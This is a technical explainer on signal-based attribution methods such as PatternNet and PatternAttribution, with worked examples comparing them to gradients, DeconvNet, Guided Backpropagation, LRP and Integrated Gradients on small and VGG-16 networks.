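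Checking the patterns is slower than computing them, because measuring ρ requires finding the best readout v for each unit separately. Solving each regression exactly would have taken too much computation, so Kindermans and colleagues fitted the readouts by gradient descent, which took about 24 hours on one GPU for each type of estimator. They used the second half of the training images for fitting and measured ρ on the validation images, which had not been used to fit either the patterns or the readouts.

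Trying the method now is slightly harder because PatternNet is not available in version 2 of the library, according to its description as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

### What if the filter is imperfect?

The derivation assumes that training has made the filter good enough to extract y. Suppose that in the two-input example the distractor has the same variance as the signal, 1/3, and that the unit has learned the filter (1, −0.5) instead of (1, −1). Its output is then y + e/2, which has variance 5/12 and covariances of 1/2 and 1/6 with the two inputs. Dividing the covariances by the variance gives the pattern (1.2, 0.4).

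So the second input, which contains only distractor, now has a third as much weight in the pattern as the first. This fraction grows with the strength of the distractor, and was three fifths in the regularisation example, where the distractor was stronger.

ρ doesn't reveal this, because it compares the residual with the output the unit actually has, and by that standard (1.2, 0.4) is perfect. Whether it is an error depends on what one wants to know. The unit's output really does rise when the distractor rises, so a faithful account of this unit should include the second input. Someone who wants to know where y itself appears would get a misleading answer.

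If y has been measured, we can avoid this problem by computing the covariance of the inputs with y instead of with the unit's output. In this example that gives (1, 0) whatever the filter is. Li and colleagues drew the same distinction in their brain scans. Their transformed weights are covariances with the age that the model predicted, while their plain correlations use the participants' actual age. For a hidden unit there is no measured y to use, because nobody knows what the unit was supposed to extract.

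A second assumption is that each unit's pattern can be estimated without regard to the other units in its layer. The formula by Haufe and colleagues for several outputs corrects for correlations between them, but Kindermans and colleagues drop this correction. For example, when the distractor variance is again 1, a unit with the filter (1, −1) outputs y, and a unit in the same layer with the filter (1, 0) outputs y + e. Their patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 0.75) when estimated separately, but (0, −1) and (1, 1) when estimated together.

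The first unit's pattern has moved from one input to the other, although neither the unit nor the data has changed. Both patterns are correct, because separate estimation measures how the inputs vary with the first output, while joint estimation measures how they vary with it when the second output is fixed. The second output is y + e, the same as the first input, so when it is fixed, y can increase only if e decreases. Separate patterns seem closer to what people mean by what a unit detects, but adding up their signals counts shared variation more than once. Here the two separately estimated signals add up to 2y + e in the first input, but that input is y + e.

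### The same unit on different data

A linear unit's pattern is cov[x] w divided by the variance of the unit's output. Only w comes from the network, and the rest comes from the images, so the same network can have different correct patterns for different data sets.

White noise is the extreme case, in which every input varies independently and by the same amount. The covariance matrix then only rescales w, and the pattern becomes w / (w·w), which points in the filter direction. Because white noise has no structure of its own, this pattern depends only on the filter. The unit with the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (1, 0) on the data of the two-input example and (0.5, −0.5) on white noise.

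Neuroscientists have long used this fact to study sensory cells. They show an animal random stimuli, record when a cell fires, and average the stimuli that preceded the spikes to get the spike-triggered average. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White noise analysis of neural networks*, define it as the sum of all stimuli, each multiplied by the number of spikes that followed it, divided by the total number of spikes. If the stimuli have a mean of zero, this average is proportional to the covariance of stimulus and response, which is the numerator of the pattern. If a ReLU unit's positive output is used as the number of spikes and the mean of y before the gate is zero, the spike-triggered average points in exactly the same direction as a₊.

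Sensory neuroscientists usually want to estimate a cell's filter, its receptive field, so they correct for the correlations in the data that signal-based methods use to find the pattern. Borji and Lin note that the spike-triggered average is an unbiased estimate of the receptive field only if the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning equally spread in every direction, as Gaussian white noise is. For correlated stimuli, the average can be corrected by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is equivalent to least squares regression. In the notation used here, this correction turns cov[x] w back into w.

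Borji and Lin applied the technique to small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. They fed each network a million random images and averaged them according to the responses of single units. They report that the resulting filters were exactly the same as the learned weights. The theory predicts this for first-layer units, up to scale and sampling error. They also averaged the noise images that a linear digit classifier assigned to each digit. These averages didn't look like digits, as one would expect if white noise mainly recovers weights.

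The explanation therefore depends on the choice of data set. Patterns estimated from ImageNet describe how a unit's output varies across ImageNet photographs. A hospital using the same network on X-rays would have to estimate new patterns from X-rays, even if it left every weight unchanged.

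## How do PatternNet and PatternAttribution explain a whole network?

A pattern estimates the signal in a unit's direct inputs from that unit's output. These inputs are pixels only in the first layer. In higher layers, they are the outputs of units in the layer below, and each of those units has a signal in its own inputs. PatternNet and PatternAttribution therefore repeat this step layer by layer until they reach the image.

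### The two backward passes

Kindermans and colleagues define both methods as the backward pass of an ordinary gradient computation, but replace the weights with other numbers. Once every unit has a pattern, explaining an image takes seven steps.

1. Run the image forward through the network. Record which ReLU gates open and which position has the largest value in each max-pooling neighbourhood.
2. Choose an output unit, usually the one with the highest score. The score is the unit's weighted sum before the softmax, a last step that turns scores into probabilities.
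3. Give that unit its own score as a starting value, and give every other output unit zero.
4. At each dense or convolutional layer, multiply each unit's value by its pattern a₊ for PatternNet, or by w ⊙ a₊ for PatternAttribution. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the first weight by the first entry of the pattern and so on. If several units share an input, add up what they pass to it.
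5. At each ReLU, keep the values of units whose gates were open and set the others to zero.
6. At each max-pooling step, pass the whole value to the position that had the largest value in the forward pass.
7. Ignore biases throughout, and stop at the pixels. In PatternNet's colour picture, mid-grey stands for zero. PatternAttribution's heat map usually shows the sum of the colour channels.

The pattern for inactive inputs, a₋, plays no part below the output layer, because a unit with a closed gate passes nothing on.

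The explanation depends on which output unit is chosen. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, describes a network that misread a handwritten 3 as a 2. Several methods marked the top and left strokes as evidence for a 2. When he explained the score for 3 instead, they marked the left stroke as evidence against a 3. He warns that such readings are presumptions and depend on the explanations being meaningful.

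The starting value matters less because doubling it only doubles every number in the result. Kindermans and colleagues remove this difference in scale by dividing each PatternNet picture by its largest absolute value before drawing it.

The backward pass assigns nothing to biases, because a constant input doesn't covary with anything and so its entry in the pattern is zero. But the score being distributed still includes the bias. In the living room example, a bias of 1 would raise the output from 2 to 3 and the estimated signal in the cushion from 0.4 to 0.6, although the cat would be no brighter.

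Steps 4 to 6 use only the image's open gates and winning positions, not its pixel values. Two images with the same open gates and winning positions therefore get the same picture, up to scale, even if their distractors are very different. In a network without gates or max-pooling, every image gets the same picture.

### PatternAttribution as a learned root point

Kindermans and colleagues derive PatternAttribution from the deep Taylor decomposition, which explains a unit's output by comparing the actual input x with a root point x₀, an input for which the output is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slope at one point. For a weighted sum it is exact, and since w·x₀ = 0, it gives y = w·(x − x₀). Each term of this sum belongs to one input. If the backward pass has assigned the unit a relevance r, input i receives the share

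wᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) r / y

The result depends on the choice of root point, and a unit has infinitely many. In the living room, where the filter is (5, −5), three of the distractors considered earlier for the photograph (0.7, 0.3) can serve as root points:

| Root point | Input minus root point | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (3.5, −1.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.2) | (1, 1) |
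| (0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0) | (2, 0) |

All three attributions satisfy completeness. The first row uses a black photograph as the root point, which corresponds to the basic LRP rule. The second row uses the root point closest to the actual photograph. The third row uses the photograph as it would look without the cat.

Choosing a root point therefore amounts to estimating the distractor. PatternAttribution sets x₀ = x − a₊y. This is always a root point, because w·a₊ = 1 and so w·x₀ = y − y = 0. Substituting it into the formula gives each input the share

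wᵢ a₊ᵢ y r / y = wᵢ a₊ᵢ r

The output y cancels, so the method needs only a backward pass with w ⊙ a₊ in place of w. The root point is "learned" because the training images determine a₊, and therefore what the photograph without the cat should look like. The root point may not be a realistic input, because in a hidden layer x − a₊y can contain negative numbers, which the ReLUs below never produce.

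Because the entries of w ⊙ a₊ add up to 1, each unit passes on all the value it received. But some of that value can be lost at the next ReLU. Suppose the output unit divides its score equally between two hidden units, and one of them has a closed gate for this image. The backward pass then discards half of the score, even though the closed unit contributed nothing to it. So the heat map of a network with gates may not add up to the score.

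### A two-layer network by hand

The following example is an original calculation, not one from the papers on these methods. Take the data x = (1, 0) y + (1, 1) e again, where y and e are independent, average zero and have variance 1/3. A linear network has two hidden units and one output unit:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂, output = h₁ + h₂

The output equals x₁ because the two x₂ terms cancel. On these data h₁ equals y and h₂ equals e, so their patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The output is y + e, which has variance 2/3 and covariance 1/3 with each hidden unit, so the output unit's pattern is (1/2, 1/2).

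For the input (3, 1), the hidden units have values 2 and 1, and the output is 3. PatternNet starts with the output of 3 and passes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to each hidden unit. The first unit contributes 1.5 × (1, 0) and the second contributes 1.5 × (1, 1), which add up to (3, 1.5).

We can check this against a single unit that computes the same function with the filter (1, 0). Its pattern is the covariance of the inputs with x₁, (2/3, 1/3), divided by the variance of x₁, 2/3, which gives (1, 1/2). Multiplying this by the output of 3 gives (3, 1.5). PatternNet therefore returns the exact signal estimate for the function x₁. The estimate includes the second input because x₂ tends to be high when x₁ is high, even though the function ignores x₂.

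PatternAttribution also passes 1.5 to each hidden unit, because the output unit's weights are both 1. For h₁, w ⊙ a is (1, −1) ⊙ (1, 0) = (1, 0), and for h₂ it is (0, 1) ⊙ (1, 1) = (0, 1). The result is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). In the one-layer version, w ⊙ a is (1, 0) ⊙ (1, 1/2) = (1, 0), which gives (3, 0).

| Network computing x₁ | PatternNet | PatternAttribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
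| One layer | (3, 1.5) | (3, 0) |
| Two layers | (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Both networks return the same output for every input, and both attributions add up to 3. Yet half of the score moves to x₂, which has no effect on the output, because PatternAttribution multiplies by the weights at each layer separately. The hidden unit h₁ uses x₂ with a weight of −1, and h₂ uses it with a weight of 1. These contributions cancel in the function, but PatternAttribution multiplies the one through h₁ by a pattern entry of zero, so it no longer cancels the one through h₂.

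PatternAttribution therefore depends on how a function is divided into layers. This is defensible if an explanation should describe the computation a network performs, since the two-layer network does extract e and add it back. But someone who reads the heat map as a list of the pixels that matter to the output would be wrong about x₂. Alber notes that programmers can also divide the same trained network into layers in different ways, and that nobody had worked out how this choice affects the explanations.

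### Counting the same signal twice

PatternNet gave the right answer in this example because the two hidden units are uncorrelated. When units are correlated, adding up their separately estimated signals counts the shared part more than once.

The simplest case is a network with two identical hidden units, both computing x₁ − x₂, and an output unit that adds them. For the input (3, 1), each hidden unit outputs 2, so the output is 4. The output unit's pattern is (1/2, 1/2), so each hidden unit gets back its own value of 2. Each then contributes 2 × (1, 0), and PatternNet adds these to get (4, 0). The correct signal estimate is (2, 0), because the input contains y = 2 only once. PatternNet's estimate for x₁ is larger than x₁ itself, which is 3. With ten identical hidden units, the estimate would be ten times too large.

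Rescaling the picture for display would remove this error if it were uniform, but some signals in a network have more copies than others. Suppose we split h₁ in the earlier two-layer network into two identical units with output weights of 1/2 each. The network still computes x₁, but PatternNet now returns (4.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 1.5), so the second input looks one third as strong as the first instead of half as strong.

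This happens even if the units are only partly correlated. Suppose a network passes x₁ and x₂ through a hidden layer unchanged and then outputs x₁. The two hidden units are correlated because both contain e, and PatternNet returns (4.5, 3). Convolutional layers have many such correlations, since each pixel away from the edge of an image lies in nine overlapping 3×3 patches, and neighbouring patches usually look alike.

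Haufe and colleagues' formula for several outputs would remove this error in a linear network. It multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix of the hidden units, which cancels the covariance matrix in the next layer's pattern and leaves the exact pattern of the whole function. In a network with gates, the set of active units changes from image to image, so no single correction fits all images.

PatternAttribution handles exact copies better. In the network with h₁ split in two, each copy has half the weight, so it receives half the value, and the result is still (1.5, 1.5). PatternNet is therefore sensitive to redundancy even in cases where PatternAttribution is not. However, PatternAttribution can fail when units are uncorrelated, a case in which PatternNet is exact.

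### Patterns along a path

Both methods return nothing at all if the relevant gates are closed, even if the output is high. This is the saturation problem. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, demonstrate it on the function

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − z)

which equals z up to z = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Their data are x = (1, 0) z + (1, 1) e, so a network can compute z as x₁ − x₂. For any z above 1 the gate is closed, and the gradient is zero. A PatternAttribution heat map is then empty, although z is the reason that the output is 1 and not 0.

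Integrated Gradients is an older method that avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. It averages these gradients and multiplies each entry of the average by the difference between the input and the baseline at that entry. Some of the points lie where the gate is still open, so the average isn't zero. But the gradient of this network consists of weights, so the distractor input x₂ receives attribution too.

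Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients combines the two methods. At each point on the line, it runs PatternAttribution's backward pass instead of computing an ordinary gradient:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of Gᵢ along the line from b to x

where b is the baseline and G is the modified gradient, the result of PatternAttribution's backward pass with a starting value of 1. For a single linear unit, this equals the Integrated Gradients attribution multiplied by the pattern, as Schwarzenberg and Castle show.

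In their test function, the modified gradient is (1, 0) while the gate is open and (0, 0) afterwards. With z = 2 and a baseline of (0, 0), the gate is open for the first half of the line, so the average is (0.5, 0). The ordinary gradient averages (0.5, −0.5). Working this through for three inputs with z = 2 and different distractors gives:

| Input | e | Output | Integrated Gradients | PatternAttribution | Pattern-Guided |
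| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (0, −2) | −2 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The combined method assigns nothing to x₂ in any row, as Schwarzenberg and Castle wanted. But the attribution to x₁ varies with the distractor, and in the last row it is zero, so the heat map is empty even though the output is 1. PatternAttribution removes the distractor by replacing the input with a multiple of the pattern, but Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients multiplies by the actual input, which brings the distractor back in every input that also contains signal. It also violates completeness, since the attributions in the second row add up to 1.5.

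Schwarzenberg and Castle's method can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so it lacks implementation invariance. They leave open whether it has this property. For the two networks that compute x₁, the modified gradients are (1, 0) with one layer and (0.5, 0.5) with two. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input (3, 1) therefore gets the attribution (3, 0) from the one-layer network and (1.5, 0.5) from the two-layer network.

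The method also takes one backward pass for every point on the line, and the user has to choose a baseline. Alber used 32 points for ordinary Integrated Gradients and found that its heat maps changed considerably between black, grey and white baselines. But Schwarzenberg and Castle report that the combined method outperformed both of the methods it combines in an experiment on VGG-16.

### Software and supported architectures

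The original code used Theano and Lasagne, two Python libraries for neural networks. The notebook *PatternNet and PatternLRP*, on notebook.community, shows how to use the code. It downloads ready-made patterns for VGG-16 and uses them to explain the network's output for one image. "PatternLRP" appears to be an earlier name for PatternAttribution. A companion notebook computes new patterns for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

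Version 2 of iNNvestigate, the library by Alber and colleagues, lacks PatternNet and apparently also PatternAttribution, which is missing from the list of methods in the library's description. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate*, release 2.0.1 removed the "fit" command, which version 1 used to estimate patterns from training data. A user asked for PatternAttribution in August 2022, and the request was still open on GitHub in 2024. The methods seem unlikely to return soon, since Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate* lists no commits to the project in the year before its last check.

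Schwarzenberg and Castle published code for their combined method in PyTorch, which is now more commonly used than either of the original libraries. The code builds on a collection called PyTorch Visual Attribution, which also supplied the VGG-16 patterns. Anyone who wants to explain a different network has to estimate patterns for it first.

Kindermans and colleagues derived their rules for networks made of weighted sums, ReLUs, max-pooling and a final softmax. These include VGG-16 but few recent networks. Alber argues that the code for methods of this kind either works on newer image classifiers or is easy to adapt. In his implementation, layers with weights use patterns and all other layers use the ordinary gradient. This lets the code run on other networks, but the results may not mean the same thing as in the networks the rules were derived for.

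*Residual connections* add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, as in the image classifier ResNet-50. The gradient of a sum passes the full value to both branches. If PatternAttribution follows the same rule, then ignoring closed gates, its total doubles at every residual connection. Treating the addition as a unit with its own pattern would instead divide the value between the branches. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) added support for residual connections to iNNvestigate to test explanation methods on ResNet-50, but their theoretical analysis of PatternAttribution uses only one set of patterns, from VGG-16.

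*Batch normalisation* rescales and shifts each unit's output, using averages collected during training. In a finished network this step is linear, so a programmer can merge it into the weights of the layer before it or treat it as a separate layer. Both choices give the same result with the single linear pattern, but they may not with a₊. If normalisation is a separate layer, the convolutional layer before it has no ReLU directly after it, so a program might estimate the convolutional layer's pattern from all inputs instead of only the active ones. For the unit with eight inputs worked out by hand earlier, that would change the pattern from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), even if the normalisation changed nothing. More immediately, version 2 of iNNvestigate had an unresolved error with batch normalisation layers, which a developer reported on GitHub in October 2022.

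*Transformers* pose a more basic problem. Their attention layers multiply one quantity computed from the input by another. The multipliers therefore change with every input, so there is no fixed filter w for which to estimate a pattern. In 2019, Alber listed attention layers among the open challenges for most methods that use a custom backward pass. None of the software described here documents PatternNet or PatternAttribution for transformers. One can still estimate patterns for individual units in a transformer's ordinary dense layers, but producing a picture in input space requires a rule for every layer between the unit and the input.

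## How do the rules differ from gradients, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP?

Most of the older methods differ from PatternNet only in when they let a value through a ReLU and in what they pass to each input of a weighted sum. In the table, r is the value a unit receives from the layer above, y is the unit's weighted sum, w is its filter and x is its inputs.

| Method | r passes the gate if | Input i receives | Meant to show |
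| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | y > 0 | wᵢ r | function |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 | wᵢ r | signal |
| Guided Backpropagation | y > 0 and r > 0 | wᵢ r | signal |
| LRP with the z-rule | y > 0 | wᵢ xᵢ r / y | attribution |
| w²-rule | y > 0 | wᵢ² r / (w·w) | attribution |
| PatternNet | y > 0 | a₊ᵢ r | signal |
| PatternAttribution | y > 0 | wᵢ a₊ᵢ r | attribution |

The w²-rule comes from the deep Taylor decomposition, which generalises LRP. The z-rule treats a bias as a weight on a constant input and assigns it a share of the relevance.

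Integrated Gradients averages ordinary gradients between a baseline b and the image, so it has no layer rule of its own. The result is an attribution whose entries add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

### Three ways through a gate

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared the saliency map with DeconvNet layer by layer and found that only the ReLU step differs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had designed DeconvNet to reconstruct the activity of each layer from the layer above. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so they removed negative numbers from the reconstruction.

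Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, removed negative values for a different reason. A negative value belongs to a unit that lowers the score, and they wanted to see only what raises it. They had also trained a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no record of where the maxima were, and it failed to produce recognisable shapes for the higher layers. Guided Backpropagation, which applies both gate conditions, worked well on those layers.

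A small network with three hidden ReLU units and output h₁ − h₂ + h₃ illustrates what the conditions do. For the input (3, 1), the output is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

| Hidden unit | Filter | y | r | Gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided Backpropagation passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0) | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
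| Result at the input | | | | (1, −2) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

The gradient describes the function correctly, since raising the second input by 0.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.8. DeconvNet returns 0 for the first input because it passes a value back through h₃, even though h₃ was closed and contributed nothing. Guided Backpropagation leaves out h₂, although half of the second input's influence passes through it.

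In a linear model there are no gates, and all three methods return w.

### What each rule takes the signal to be

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation multiply by the weights at every layer. Their result can only be the signal if each unit's signal lies along its filter. Kindermans and colleagues write this hidden assumption as a signal estimator,

S(x) = w y / (w·w)

where dividing by w·w ensures that the filter extracts exactly y from the estimate. The w²-rule uses the same filter estimator and then multiplies it by the weights to get an attribution. The assumption holds if the distractor is orthogonal to the signal, but not in general.

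The z-rule corresponds to the identity estimator, S(x) = x, which treats the whole input as signal. For a linear unit its attribution is w ⊙ x, the sum of w ⊙ s and w ⊙ d. With the filter (1, −1) and the input (3, 1), made of the signal (2, 0) and the distractor (1, 1), these two parts are (2, 0) and (1, −1). The distractor's part sums to zero, so it doesn't change the total, but it raises one input's attribution and lowers the other's. Kindermans and colleagues blame such changes for the noise in z-rule heat maps. In their earlier workshop paper, they considered the z-rule reliable for units in higher layers, where previous research had found less noise, and advised caution only in lower layers.

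For Integrated Gradients, the implied signal of a linear unit is x − b, where b is the baseline, so the baseline is treated as the distractor. Using a black image as the baseline gives the same attribution as the z-rule. The baseline (1, 1) would give the correct attribution of (2, 0), but choosing it requires knowing the distractor in this particular input, which patterns are supposed to estimate.

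Here is what the methods return for this input, which comes from the two-input data with y = 2 and e = 1:

| Method | Implied signal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | none | (1, −1) |
| DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation | along (1, −1) | (1, −1), up to scale |
| Gradient times input, z-rule, Integrated Gradients from zero | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| w²-rule | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| PatternNet | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
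| PatternAttribution | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution give the same result only because the weight on the first input is 1. In the living room, the signal was (0.4, 0) and the attribution was (2, 0).

Many heat maps labelled LRP or deep Taylor come from variants that are not in the table. One is the z⁺-rule, which divides r among the inputs whose contribution wᵢxᵢ is positive, in proportion to that contribution. For the input (3, 1) it returns (2, 0), the same as PatternAttribution. It does this without estimating the distractor, because the cancelling input has a negative contribution. If the distractor instead lies along (1, −1), the filter is (1, 1), and y = 2 and e = −1 produce the input (1, 1). Both contributions are now positive, so the z⁺-rule returns (1, 1), while the correct attribution is still (2, 0).

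Sixt and colleagues describe a more general version that multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, where α − β = 1. The common choice of α = 2 and β = 1 gives (4, −2) for the input (3, 1).

### Why the z-rule equals gradient times input

The z-rule and gradient times input share a row in the table, and their equivalence extends beyond linear units. In an appendix to the workshop paper, Kindermans and colleagues work down from the top layer to prove that the two are identical in any network with only weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling.

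The output unit starts with its own score, so r = y. Each of its inputs receives wᵢ xᵢ y / y = wᵢ xᵢ. Since wᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to that input, the claim holds for the highest layer.

Now suppose it holds at some layer, so that every unit j there has the value gⱼ hⱼ, where hⱼ is the unit's output after the ReLU and gⱼ is the gradient of the score with respect to it. An input k to this layer receives

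Σⱼ gⱼ hⱼ wⱼₖ xₖ / yⱼ

For an open unit hⱼ equals yⱼ, and the two cancel. A closed unit has hⱼ = 0 and passes nothing on, just as in the gradient. What remains is xₖ times the sum of gⱼ wⱼₖ over the open units, and by the chain rule that sum is the gradient with respect to xₖ. So the claim also holds one layer further down. Max-pooling changes nothing, because both methods send the whole value to the winning position. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives

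attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂score/∂xᵢ

For this reason, Sixt and colleagues group the z-rule with the gradient methods and not with the modified backward passes.

The equivalence gives the z-rule one clear advantage over PatternAttribution. The gradient depends only on the function, so dividing the function into layers differently can't change the result. In the two-layer network that computed x₁ from h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₂, the z-rule assigns 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂ for the input (3, 1). It then passes (3, −1) from h₁ to the inputs and (0, 1) from h₂. The sum is (3, 0), the same as in the one-layer version, whereas PatternAttribution moved half of the score to x₂.

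It also explains why a black pixel with the value 0 gets no attribution, however much the score depends on it. Kindermans and colleagues saw this on handwritten digits with black backgrounds, where the z-rule assigned almost nothing to the area outside the strokes. For an image of a 4, the saliency map and a rule based on learned directions both marked the gap between the two upright strokes as important. That makes sense, because closing the gap would turn the 4 into a 9.

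### Why the older pictures look so good

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation produce pictures that are much cleaner than saliency maps and often show recognisable eyes, fur and outlines. This is surprising if the two methods use the wrong signal direction, which should make their pictures poor. The linear analysis can't explain the difference, because all three methods are the same in a linear model.

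Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the visualizations look like the input photograph because they partly reproduce it. They start with an untrained network made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer, with random weights in both layers.

For a given image patch, we can split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. A unit's gate is open exactly when the part along the patch is positive. If we add up the filters of all open units, the parts at right angles point in many different directions and average out, while the parts along the patch all point the same way and accumulate. The sum is therefore roughly a multiple of the patch. Putting every patch back in its place restores the image.

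Guided Backpropagation computes this sum because it keeps only open units and gives them only positive values. The gradient gives about half of the open units a negative value, so the patch cancels out of the sum. DeconvNet also keeps only positive values, but it includes closed units, whose filters point away from the patch, so the patch cancels out there too.

We can check this by hand with an extreme case, a network that has two hidden units for each of the eight filters (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±1, ±1). The output unit adds one unit of each pair and subtracts the other, so the output is 0 for every input. For the input (3, 1), the open filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

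- The gradient counts each open filter once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which gives (0, 0).
- DeconvNet counts each of the eight filters once, which also gives (0, 0).
- Guided Backpropagation counts each of the four open filters once, which gives (3, 1).

So Guided Backpropagation, started from 1, reproduces the input of a network whose output doesn't depend on its input. The exact match is a coincidence, since (2, 1) opens the same gates and would also produce (3, 1). With more filters, the match improves for every input. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to recover a 3×3 patch of colour pixels with an error below 0.1.

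Strictly, the derivation recovers each patch divided by its length, and it yields the original image under the assumption that all patches have the same length. I expect this division to even out the contrast in a real photograph, making faint texture look stronger than it was.

Their experiments support the theory for random networks. With 256 random filters of seven by seven pixels, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable tabby cat, while DeconvNet and the saliency map produced noise. Adding a max-pooling layer made DeconvNet's picture recognisable too, because the winning position in a neighbourhood usually belongs to an open unit, so the recorded positions largely substitute for the missing gate condition. Small patches also help, since a dense layer has to recover the whole image at once. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a dense layer produced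 a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

Training changes the picture mostly by removing parts of it. Trained filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges open few gates and disappear. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Because the trained weights determine which patches survive, what remains is to some extent a selection of the relevant object. But Nie and colleagues found that this selection hardly depends on the class being explained. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they drew pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the other two methods.

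Noise may account for some of that gap, because two noisy pictures differ a lot pixel by pixel even if they mark the same regions. It is harder for noise to explain the result of a second test. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the pictures from DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same.

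Their theoretical account of trained networks is weaker than the one for random networks. They explain why the class makes no difference by noting that two units in VGG-16's first dense layer have weights with very similar histograms, and infer that both units would produce nearly the same picture. But similar histograms only mean that the units have similar numbers of large and small weights, and those weights could connect to entirely different inputs.

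Sixt and colleagues later reported results that agree with those of Nie and colleagues, including in tests that randomise a network's layers. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) names relatively high-resolution heat maps as these methods' main strength, but notes that the methods violate the sensitivity axiom. This axiom requires a method to give credit to an input if changing that input alone changes the output, and a closed gate can block that credit.

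The argument about random filters doesn't directly apply to PatternNet, because PatternNet doesn't remove negative values during the backward pass. But it does weaken one kind of evidence for PatternNet. Kindermans and colleagues count it as a success that PatternNet recovers a signal close to the original image without the extra ReLUs. But the identity estimator recovers the original image perfectly, and they call that result uninformative about how the network operates.

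### What the gradient gets right

The gradient in the table of results differs from (2, 0) because it measures how the output responds to a change in each input. If the second input rises from 1 to 2 and the first stays at 3, the output falls from 2 to 1, exactly as the gradient of −1 predicts. PatternNet and PatternAttribution both return 0 for the second input, but this does not mean that the input has no effect on the output.

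The filter is also the best direction for changing the output. A step of length 1 along it raises the output by √2, about 1.41, which is more than a step of that length in any other direction. The same step along the pattern (1, 0) raises the output by 1. Nie and colleagues used this to make the altered panda, shifting every pixel slightly according to the sign of the gradient. To learn how an attacker could fool a network, or what a repainted wall would do to the cat detector, one should therefore look at the gradient.

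Unlike the pattern, the gradient doesn't depend on how the data vary. It holds for any input change small enough to leave the gates unchanged, including changes that never occur in the data.

Kindermans and colleagues don't dispute this, but they criticize a further step that users often take. Simonyan and colleagues took it in 2013. Starting from a linear model, Simonyan and colleagues treated the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel, and expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object. This expectation fails in the living room, where the wall has as large a weight as the cushion.

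Saliency maps worked better on real photographs than the linear example suggests. Simonyan and colleagues used them to mark likely object pixels, extended these to whole regions of similar colour, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, without training on object locations. The winning entry, which did train on them, had an error rate of 29.9%. The colour step contributed to the result, but it needed a reasonable starting point. Perhaps the weights that cancel distractors often fall on or near the object, since convolutional filters compare neighbouring pixels. In that case, a saliency map could locate an object quite well and still misidentify which of its pixels carry the signal.

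## What did the experiments on trained networks find?

Researchers have tried signal-based methods on handwritten digits, photographs, product reviews and brain recordings. All of these experiments used small or older networks, and the ones on photographs all used VGG-16.

### Handwritten digits with added noise

For their 2016 workshop paper, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.8. They compared the saliency map and the z-rule with two rules of their own. The w⁺-rule applies the w²-rule in every layer but passes relevance only to inputs that are not zero. The a⁺-rule does the same with directions estimated by regression, which makes it a forerunner of PatternAttribution. (Its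 plus sign refers to active inputs, whereas the one in a₊ refers to images that activate the unit itself.)

Without noise, the z-rule gave a very crisp heat map, partly because it assigns no relevance to black pixels, but the map deteriorated as the noise increased. The saliency map had a noisy background but stayed quite stable. The w⁺ and a⁺ maps also changed much less than the z-rule's. The w⁺-rule gave positive relevance to the entire image, while the a⁺-rule concentrated it on the centre, where the digits differ.

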